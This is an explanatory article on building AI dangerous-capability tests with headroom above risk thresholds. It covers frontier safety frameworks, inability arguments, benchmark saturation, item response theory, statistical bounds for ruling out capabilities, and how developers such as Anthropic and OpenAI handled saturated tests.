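# Designing AI capability tests with headroom above risk thresholds

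## Capability tests, risk thresholds and why tests run out

A capability test is a set of tasks that evaluators give an AI model to find out what it can do when it tries. The tasks may be questions about laboratory procedures, simulated computer networks to break into, or research code to speed up. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes the aim as measuring whether a model can solve a given task, and how well. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document that reports their tests of a new model.

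Some of these results trigger decisions. Since September 2023, AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out in advance which capabilities would call for stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve such frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a government has said that a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, METR quotes a threshold from Anthropic's policy, the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a post on the third version of that policy, Anthropic (2026) calls the principle an if-then commitment. If a model exceeds the threshold, the company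 adopts stricter safeguards, for example against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

A threshold of this kind is stated in terms of people and weapons, so it takes an argument to show whether a model's test score on a list of tasks means the model has crossed it.

### Arguing from failure

A rule-in is the conclusion that a model has reached a risk threshold. A rule-out is the conclusion that a model is below the threshold, based on its failures on tasks at or above that level. Safety researchers call the written case for a rule-out an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

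Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an example for cyberattacks. They start from a risk model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. In one such model, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so they choose proxy tasks, which are feasible exercises where success should go together with success at the real attack. They use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. To set a threshold score, evaluators have to know how a technical non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice would do on the same tasks with only an internet search to help them. If the AI model cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that this risk model is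 of no concern. The conclusion holds only if evaluators have drawn out the AI model's full ability with good prompts, tools such as a web browser, and extra training on worked examples. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds the condition that the AI model must stay incapable throughout deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.

The scores of the non-expert and the apprentice are human baselines, which are the scores or working times of people who did the same tasks as the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) asks for identical instructions, answer formats and tools, and proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would be wrong for most risk thresholds, because the people have to match the actors in the risk model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) draws on more than 800 attempts by software, machine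 learning and security professionals with about five years' experience on average. A baseline from this group means something quite different from one based on undergraduates. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and the resources they could use.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests cannot set any upper bound on capability. A solved task proves that the model can solve it, but a failed task may only mean that nobody has yet found the right way to use the model. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With new scaffolding (the software and tools around a model), the same model exploited 71% of them in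 a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Their conclusion is probably too strong as practical advice. Goemans and colleagues accept that tests can miss capabilities, and respond with more thorough elicitation and with thresholds low enough that a later jump in performance need not amount to a dangerous capability. Still, evaluators who rule out a capability can claim only that the model is below the threshold given the best methods they had.

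### Forty tasks and three models

Suppose a developer tests three models on forty computer-security tasks, ten at each of four levels of difficulty. The developer has set its risk threshold at level three, and counts a model as having reached it once the model can solve half of all tasks of that difficulty.

| Tasks solved | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (threshold) | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
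| Weak model | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 40 |
| Middling model | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 23 of 40 |
| Strong model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 of 40 |

The weak model fails all ten tasks at level three. If its true success rate there were one half, it would fail all ten only about one time in a thousand. Assuming proper elicitation, the developer can rule out a success rate that high.

The middling model's score of four out of ten neither rules the capability out nor establishes it. A model that could solve half of such tasks would score four or lower more than a third of the time (386 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of success and failure). But the middling model's failures at level four do show that it is well short of solving half of the tasks at that level.

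The strong model has clearly passed the threshold on these tasks, but the developer cannot tell by how much, because a far more capable model would also score 39 or 40. The single failure may come from a faulty task.

For models like this one the test has reached saturation, the state in which models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them or bounds their ability from above. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give a statistical version. They take the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

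R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 0 when the top models' scores differ clearly and 1 when they tie. Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error as if a test of *n* tasks had only √*n*, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. If the best model on the forty-task test scored 39 and the fifth best 37, the index would be about 0.84. In their study, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more.

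A high index alone does not mean that a test has run out of headroom, since five models may also tie at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and reserve "saturation" for ties near the highest score that the benchmark seems to allow. If five models tie at 12 out of 40, the test cannot rank them, but each model's 28 failures are still evidence of its limits. A test can also remain informative after models reach the human baseline, because they can differ measurably above it. Models can come close to that baseline quickly. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on finding and fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with roughly 79% for human experts with internet access.

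Headroom is the distance, on a test's difficulty scale, from the risk threshold up to the hardest level at which the test can still tell models apart. The forty-task test has at most one level of headroom, from three to four. Headroom depends only on the test and the threshold, so it is the same for all three models, though the amount left unused varies by model.

### Three distances

Talk of "room" or "margin" in safety testing can refer to any of three distances, and only one of them is headroom.

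A release decision depends on the distance from the current model to the threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This distance is hard to measure. An earlier version of the policy specified a sixfold "scaling buffer", but in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, because it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques (Anthropic 2026, a log of changes to the policy). A developer can have plenty of this distance and no headroom. Deleting level four from the invented test would remove the headroom but leave the weak model just as far below the threshold. The distance also shrinks with every better model, whereas headroom changes only when somebody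 changes the test or moves the threshold.

Crossing a risk threshold on a test also does not show that a model can cause actual harm. A model that solves ten exercises in a closed test environment, for example, may not be able to attack a power grid. Transformer argues that saturated benchmarks do not show that a model is dangerous, only that its developer needs some other argument that it is safe. Anthropic describes this problem in biology. Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those passes are not enough for a strong argument that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Harder test questions would not settle this, because the missing evidence concerns what people can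 do with the model outside the test.

Headroom is the distance from the risk threshold to the top of the test, so it determines how far past the threshold the test can still measure capability. It doesn't indicate how close a developer's model is to the threshold or how bad crossing it would be.

### Why stopping at the threshold is not enough

Level four may seem unnecessary, since the new safeguards switch on at level three. A developer could build a test that ends there, release any model that fails it with the old safeguards in place, and apply the new ones to any model that passes. On this view, harder tasks are expensive to write and have no benefit.

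As models near the risk threshold improve, they stop failing easy tasks, and the case that they are still below the threshold comes to depend on the hardest tasks in the set. On a test that ended at level three, the case about the middling model would depend on six failures, some of which may be spurious. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, where OpenAI found that many frequently failed tasks had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. If three of the six failures were of that sort, the model would really have solved seven tasks out of ten and be over the threshold. Ten further failures at level four would not correct those errors, but the fall from nine to four to zero does show the difficulty at which the model stops succeeding. The level-four tasks also leave room for the score to rise if better scaffolding later improves it, as happened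 with GPT-4 Turbo.

The developer may also have put the threshold in the wrong place. It chose level three based on expert judgment or human baselines, and either can be wrong. Anthropic writes that its pre-set capability levels turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that models had approached thresholds without anyone being sure that they had passed them. Suppose the developer of the forty-task test later learns, from a trial with real novices, that the capability it feared corresponds to level four. The middling model scored zero out of ten at that level, so the developer can firmly rule out the capability without a new test. If the test had ended at level three, the developer would have only the model's four out of ten on tasks that it now knows are too easy. Tasks above the threshold help only if the threshold was set too low. If the danger really begins at level two,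 the middling model has already passed that level.

Developers often set further thresholds above the first. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets a High threshold for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical threshold for those that could open unprecedented new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Among the policies that METR compares, Anthropic's has a second weapons threshold for models that substantially help state programmes, and Microsoft's grades each capability from low to critical. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds lower "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*,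 developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

When there is a second risk threshold, evaluators who find that a model passes the first need to know whether it also passes the second, and a test that stops at the first cannot be used to find out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case from August 2026. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level for cybersecurity. After a few days of tests on an upcoming model, Astra, it announced that it could not rule out Critical, a judgement that a cyber test built to detect High could not have informed. It paused internal work with Astra that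 did not yet meet stricter security rules, and eleven days later it was rewriting the framework itself, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

Every test eventually becomes too easy to measure the most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability arguments will become less central if capabilities keep accelerating, because systems will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds and developers will have to show that safeguards hold instead. How long evaluators can keep ruling out dangerous capabilities depends partly on how they build their tests, for which there are four main designs. A difficulty ladder sorts tasks into levels from easy to very hard, with some levels above the threshold, as in the forty-task test. Partial credit gives points for checkable milestones within a task, so a task that no model finishes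 can still show differences between models. Open-ended tasks have no single finished answer and are scored on quality, so scores can keep rising after every model has produced something acceptable. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which evaluators predict a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

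## How to calculate the headroom a test has

Headroom is a distance, so calculating it requires placing tasks and models on the same scale. Psychologists developed such scales for examinations in the 1950s and 1960s, partly to compare people who had answered different questions. Their method, item response theory, uses the record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate each question's difficulty and each person's ability. Researchers now apply it to AI models, with tasks in place of questions.

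### Abilities and difficulties

In the simplest version, the Rasch formula, every AI model has one number for its ability, θ, and every task has one for its difficulty, *b*. The probability *P* that the model solves the task depends only on the gap between the two:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7. A model therefore succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one logit above the task's difficulty, 88% at two logits, and 95% at three.

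Rearranging the formula gives θ − *b* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), which lets us place the first three levels of the forty-task test on a scale. The middling model solved nine of ten tasks at level two, so its ability is about ln 9 = 2.2 logits above that level's difficulty. It solved four of ten at level three, so its ability is about 0.4 logits below that level's difficulty. Levels two and three are therefore about 2.6 logits apart. The weak model's results put levels one and two about 3.0 logits apart. These figures are rough because each level has only ten tasks. The step from level three to level four can't be estimated from these results, because the weak and middling models solved nothing at level four, the strong model solved everything at level three, and neither 0% nor 100% converts to a finite number of logits. To measure that step, which is the test's whole headroom, the developer needs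 a model that solves some but not all of the tasks at both levels.

Real analyses estimate all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. These estimates can fit the results well. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gave each AI agent and each task a single number, and for a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed attempt, its formula gave the successful attempt the higher chance of success about 94% of the time. But the difficulty number reflects anything that makes agents fail, including overly strict grading and tasks that nobody could complete, so a broken task looks like a very hard one and can be mistaken for headroom.

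The Rasch formula also assumes that success rates rise equally steeply with ability on every task. A common extension multiplies θ − *b* by a number *a*, the task's discrimination, which is large when a small gain in ability moves a model from usually failing the task to usually succeeding. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this version to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so calculations that set *a* to 1, including most of those below, are approximations.

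Fitting the wrong curve causes the largest errors at the top of a test. METR uses the same formula, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. As an experiment in March 2026, it changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then its top-scoring model, so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and the test had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at the other end.

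### What a single result is worth

Suppose an evaluator wants to know a model's ability and can run one more task. If the model is almost certain to solve it, the result will hardly change the estimate. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is the square of how fast *P* changes with ability, divided by the variance of the result. Under the Rasch formula both the rate of change and the variance equal *P*(1 − *P*), so the information is also

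*I* = *P*(1 − *P*)

or *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) when tasks differ in discrimination. A task that the model solves half the time gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that it solves 95% of the time gives 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, about a fifth as much, and at 99% the figure is a twenty-fifth. Tasks that the model solves 5% or 1% of the time are equally uninformative.

The information from independent tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Ten tasks with a 50% success rate give a standard error of 0.63 logits. An evaluator would need 53 tasks with a 95% success rate to get the same standard error.

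A test's information is therefore specific to a level of ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) averages information over a chosen band of abilities, and an evaluator could compare two capability tests by averaging over the band that starts at the risk threshold. Tests tend to give little information at the ends of the ability range. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calculated the information of benchmark items at five levels of ability, and found that the share of items with almost no information was largest at the lowest and highest levels.

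The same arithmetic gives a test's usable top, the highest ability it can measure within a tolerable error. If the limit is a standard error of one logit, ten tasks of equal difficulty can measure models up to about 2.1 logits above that difficulty, and forty can measure models up to about 3.6 logits above it. Well above the tasks' difficulty, each further logit of ability cuts the information by a factor of about 2.7. Raising the top by one logit therefore takes either 2.7 times as many tasks of the same difficulty or the same number of tasks one logit harder. Adding tasks of the same difficulty is also fragile, because it relies on telling a 90% success rate from a 97% one, and one or two faulty tasks can hide that difference. A cautious evaluator would set the usable top at the difficulty of the hardest group of tasks.

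A model that solves every task has no finite ability estimate. On a test of ten tasks of difficulty 0, the chance of a perfect score is 28% for a model of ability 2, 83% for a model of ability 4, and 98% for a model of ability 6. The chance keeps rising with ability, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. Software can avoid this by starting from an assumption about which abilities are likely, as *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does for medical benchmarks. The estimate is then finite, but its upper limit comes from the assumption, not from the test. A perfect score does provide a lower limit, since ten successes out of ten show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 74%, which puts the model's ability at least one logit above the tasks' difficulty.

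### Adaptive testing

The most informative task is one that the model has an even chance of solving, so evaluators can save effort by matching tasks to the model's ability. An adaptive test starts from a rough estimate of ability, runs the task that is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. Evaluators need to know the task difficulties beforehand from other models' results.

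*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) calibrated six common benchmarks on results from 102 language models, then tested saved copies of six other models from successive stages of training. Each model's result on only ten questions from one benchmark was used to predict its rank on a related benchmark. The predictions missed by 20 places on average with random questions and plain accuracy, and by 10 with adaptive testing. Adaptive testing also kept an almost saturated test useful for longer. Late in the training of OLMo2-7B, accuracy on 500 random questions from the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag had stopped rising, but the ability estimate from 500 adaptively chosen questions was still going up.

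Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found similar savings on refusal benchmarks. On three of them, about ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random prompts, at 1–3% of the cost of the whole benchmark. The advantage shrank as the tests grew, and at 50 prompts random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. These benchmarks measure how models tend to respond rather than what they can do, so dangerous-capability tests may not allow the same savings. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same selection rule.

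An adaptive test keeps choosing tasks near the model's own level, so a weak model and a strong one may both pass about half of them, and reading the result as an ordinary percentage is misleading. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) therefore uses the fitted formula to estimate the model's score on the complete benchmark. For a decision about a risk threshold, a better selection rule is to pick the tasks that are most informative at the threshold, regardless of the model's ability.

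Adaptive testing makes better use of a test's range but cannot extend it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions none of the calibration models answered correctly all receive, in effect, the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the calibration models will quickly reach these questions, and the procedure cannot rank them by difficulty. They propose recalibrating regularly with newer models. In a capability test, this means the hardest tasks cannot be reliably ranked until some model begins to solve them.

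### How many failures a rule-out needs

A rule-out doesn't require an exact ability, only an upper bound. If a model's true success rate on some class of tasks is *p*, it fails *n* independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At any higher rate, an unbroken run of *n* failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

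| Failures in *n* tasks, no successes | Upper bound on success rate | Ability is at least this far below the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.2 logits |
| 10 | 26% | 1.1 logits |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.3 logits |
| 299 | 1.0% | 4.6 logits |

If the model fails all *n* hard tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is close to 3/*n* for larger tests. Five hard tasks are enough if the threshold is a 50% success rate, as in the forty-task test, but the developer needs 29 if a 10% success rate would be dangerous. With ten tasks, a single success raises the bound from 26% to 39%.

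*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to searches for harmful outputs and also gets 299 trials for a rate of 1%. Kaur adds that the number of trials matters less than how differently models with and without the capability would behave on them. Suppose a model with the capability succeeds on 90% of trials and a model without it succeeds on 10%. One failure then divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine. If the model without the capability would succeed on 85% of trials, even five failures divide those odds by less than eight.

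Tasks can also be too hard to show that a model is below the risk threshold. A model exactly at the threshold solves a task three logits above it only 5% of the time and would fail ten such tasks in a row 62% of the time, so ten failures would not show that a model is below the threshold. The last column of the table gives the maximum difficulty for each number of failures. Ten failures can rule out a model at the threshold only if the tasks are no more than about 1.1 logits above it, and thirty failures only if they are no more than about 2.3 logits above it. A developer therefore needs plenty of tasks close to the threshold as well as harder ones.

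The bound also covers only a single attempt. After ten failures the developer cannot exclude a success rate of 26%, and a model with that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten further attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated that the risk grows faster if an agent keeps its progress when it fails. In one example, evaluators test an agent at four successive stages of a task and see ten failures at each. If every later failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the evaluators can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single stages. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's success rate at each stage is no higher in deployment than in the test.

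### Related tasks and repeated runs

All these bounds depend on the number of independent results, which is usually smaller than the number of runs. Evaluators often run each task several times (METR typically uses eight attempts), but an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs should have had all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

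If each task is run *m* times and runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction counts *N* total runs as about *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents, measured a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. Suppose a model fails ten tasks eight times each. If the 80 failures were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be 3.7%. With the *ClawsBench* correlation, they count as about 18 independent failures, and the bound is 15%. If the runs of each task always agreed, the bound would be 26%, the same as for ten single runs. Repeating runs makes it less likely that a failure was bad luck, but it gives no information about tasks that the developer didn't include.

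Different tasks can overlap as well. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families of similar exercises among the 228 tasks. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To calculate its margins of error, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts. This method doesn't work for the clearest rule-outs, in which every attempt fails, because every random sample then contains only failures and the margin of error comes out as zero. The evaluator then has to use the formula for the upper bound, and the cautious choice for *n* is the number of families.

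### Headroom in points, doublings and months

Evaluators can express headroom in points on the score, steps of difficulty, or calendar time. These units can give very different impressions of the same test.

A test's headroom, in doublings of task length, is log₂(top / threshold), where "top" is the usable top of the test and "threshold" is the risk threshold. If the threshold lies at tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours and the usable top is at 160 hours, the headroom is log₂(160 / 40) = 2 doublings.

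To convert doublings to logits, an evaluator needs to know how much harder a task gets when its length doubles. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated task difficulties from model results alone and compared them with human working times on 170 METR tasks. One unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in working time, so a doubling adds 0.85 units. For tasks of average steepness (*a* = 1), the headroom in the example is therefore 1.7 logits, and a model at the threshold would solve about 15% of the 160-hour tasks.

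Headroom in calendar time is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, a recently measured rate, two doublings last 7.2 months. If it doubles about every six months, as Liu and colleagues estimated, they last about a year. This period starts when the best model reaches the threshold, not when the developer writes the test. Unlike the other two units, calendar time depends on the pace of progress, so the same test has fewer months of headroom when progress speeds up.

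Some doublings in task length are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian fitted flexible curves to the relation between working time and difficulty, and these predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all twelve of their measures. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The longest tasks in their data take about 30 hours, and they warn that the curve could be flat or steep beyond that. If it were flat between 40 and 160 hours, models could cross both doublings with a small gain in ability. For now, headroom quoted in doublings above 30 hours is an extrapolation.

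Score points are the least reliable of the three units. For example, two hypothetical tests could each have 100 tasks and use the 40-hour threshold. Test A has 40 easy tasks and 60 variants of a single 45-hour exercise. Test B has 90 easy tasks and 10 unrelated tasks of 160 hours each.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a model at the threshold | 40, if it cannot yet do the exercise | about 92 |
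| Points left | 60 | about 8 |
| Headroom in doublings | 0.17 | 2 |
| Headroom in months, at 3.6 per doubling | 0.6 | 7.2 |

Test A has less headroom than it seems to, because its sixty remaining points all depend on one skill. The first model to acquire that skill may go from 40 to 100 at once, less than three weeks after models reach the threshold at the assumed pace. Test B has twelve times as much headroom, even though it looks almost saturated. However, ten tasks give only a coarse measurement, and none of them is close to the threshold.

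*CWE-bench*, a test in which agents find and repair security flaws in software, shows how hard it is to interpret unused points on a real test. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven agents four times on each of its 250 tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of its attempts, leaving 33 points unused. The researchers then fitted the Rasch formula, which placed the difficulty of 66 tasks above the best agent's ability. On a task of median difficulty, the formula predicts a 77% success rate for the top four agents and 42% for the bottom five, a gap of about 1.5 logits.

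Twenty of the 250 tasks, worth 8 points, were not solved by any agent on any attempt. The results give no finite estimate of their difficulty, so these tasks could extend the scale by half a logit or by five. Liu and colleagues left tasks of this kind out of their analysis of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. Some of the failures on *CWE-bench* may not reflect difficulty, because the scoring also counts an attempt as failed when the AI provider's safety filter blocks the request. Before counting such points as headroom, a developer needs evidence other than the models' scores, such as how long people took to complete the tasks.

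## Where a risk threshold falls on a test's scale

In the forty-task example, the developer simply declared that the threshold lay at level three. For a real threshold, somebody has to decide which score on which test corresponds to the policy's wording before anyone can calculate the test's headroom.

### From a sentence to a score

One approach is to name a score before running the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards) gives an example from CoBench, an internal test in which the model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and possibly much more. A score of 70% would therefore be evidence that a model cannot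 replace the staff, but a score of 90% would not show that it can.

Other tests base the mark on experts' scores. For a set of virology questions in the same system card, the mark is the experts' average score of 22.1%. For a task in modelling and designing biological sequences, Anthropic has results from 57 people at the leading edge of the field and uses two marks, their 75th-percentile score and their top score.

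A developer can also define the threshold as a multiple of what people achieve unaided. In an uplift trial, evaluators give the same assignment to people with the model and people without it, then divide the aided group's average score by the unaided group's. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the largest possible multiple depends on how well the unaided group does. A threshold of fourfold improvement falls at 80% if the unaided group averages 20%, but at an unreachable 120% if that group averages 30%. Multiples of speed have no such ceiling. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, is a doubling of the pace of its own AI progress.

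An expert baseline near the top of a question set leaves very little range above it. Suppose that all the questions are equally difficult, and that faulty answer keys make differences above 95% meaningless. The Rasch formula then gives the headroom for each possible place of the threshold:

| Threshold at a score of | Example | Points left | Headroom in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | experts on the virology questions | 73 | 4.2 |
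| 50% | | 45 | 2.9 |
| 79% | experts on the LAB-Bench error-finding task | 16 | 1.6 |
| 85% | Anthropic's mark on CoBench | 10 | 1.2 |
| 90% | | 5 | 0.7 |

Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology questions, about 1.6 logits above the average expert and 2.6 logits below 95%, where the test tops out. A model that beat the 79% baseline by the same 1.6 logits would already be at 95%. These figures are rough because real questions vary in difficulty, but the higher the experts score, the sooner a model that passes them will reach the top of the test.

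A model can also beat experts on a test while remaining below a risk threshold. Mythos 5.1 passed most of the marks that Anthropic set as "benchmarks of notable capability" on its automated biology tests. On sequence prediction, one of the model's runs beat the best human participant. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below its higher weapons threshold, which concerns replacing the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons. The company considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging risk.

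### Which result would change the conclusion

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed the test reports for the leading models of early 2025 and found that developers seldom explained how they got from scores to conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of the High threshold but did not say which scores would have put them over it. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI judged this insufficient for a dangerous capability but did not say what score would have been sufficient. Anthropic published thresholds for many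 of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant, and Stein-Perlman calls two of them absurd.

Stein-Perlman gives the example of Anthropic's version of LAB-Bench. When Anthropic reported on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that this test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities. When it reported on the Claude 4 models, it neither repeated nor withdrew that statement, and noted only that the models were below the threshold.

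A commenter on the post defended the high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require long-term memory or learning on the job, and that much of the difference between test scores and practical usefulness comes from those abilities. A model might therefore do very well on the tests and still be of limited use. But the commenter finds the thresholds defensible only if current tests are close to worthless as markers of capability, in which case the results give the developer little evidence for its conclusion. The claim that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for dangerous capability is easier to defend. A developer could then rely on the tests for as long as models fail them, but would have to find something else once models pass.

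Fixing a threshold score in advance does not determine the decision if the developer can set the result aside. In a test of how well models run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic had associated with its higher tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons for doubt, but they applied before anyone ran the test. A low score would presumably have counted as reassurance, so the test could only have provided evidence against assigning the higher tier.

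Some thresholds have no score attached. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. No benchmark percentage corresponds to "many" or "hardened", and OpenAI cited expert assessments alongside test results in its August announcement about Astra. The released model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that OpenAI (2026) rated Critical.

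### What developers did when the tests filled up

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company's automated tests of AI research could no longer rule out that the model had met the threshold. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 staff members, none of whom judged that the model had met it. If the 16 had been drawn independently from a larger staff, the formula for an unbroken run of failures would give an upper bound of 17% on the share who would say yes. The real bound is looser, because colleagues share impressions. It is also unclear what share would matter, but if one experienced researcher in six believed that a model could do the job, a cautious company would want to know why before ruling out that it had met the threshold.

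OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt and made the opposite decision. It could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had High capability in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. When a test is saturated, the developer must either assume that the model has crossed the threshold and accept safeguards that may be unnecessary, or assume that it has not and look for other evidence to support that.

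Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, reports that the model beat the best human performance on every automated AI research task, and describes the set as saturated. The scores still separated the models, however. Mythos Preview made one piece of code run 399 times faster, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6, and sped up the training of a language model 52-fold, compared with 34-fold. The tests could still measure improvement above the best human score, but nothing indicated which speedup in that range would correspond to replacing a researcher. Without a threshold on the scale, the extra range could not count as headroom. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any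 earlier model.

Anthropic also surveyed its staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, which puts the threshold at around fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this conversion. If productivity means how fast people get their work done, a fortyfold increase should far more than double the pace of progress, so the threshold would be much lower on the survey's scale. METR suspects that staff overestimated their own gains, which would put the model further below the threshold. The model's distance from the threshold is uncertain because both the fourfold and fortyfold estimates are in doubt.

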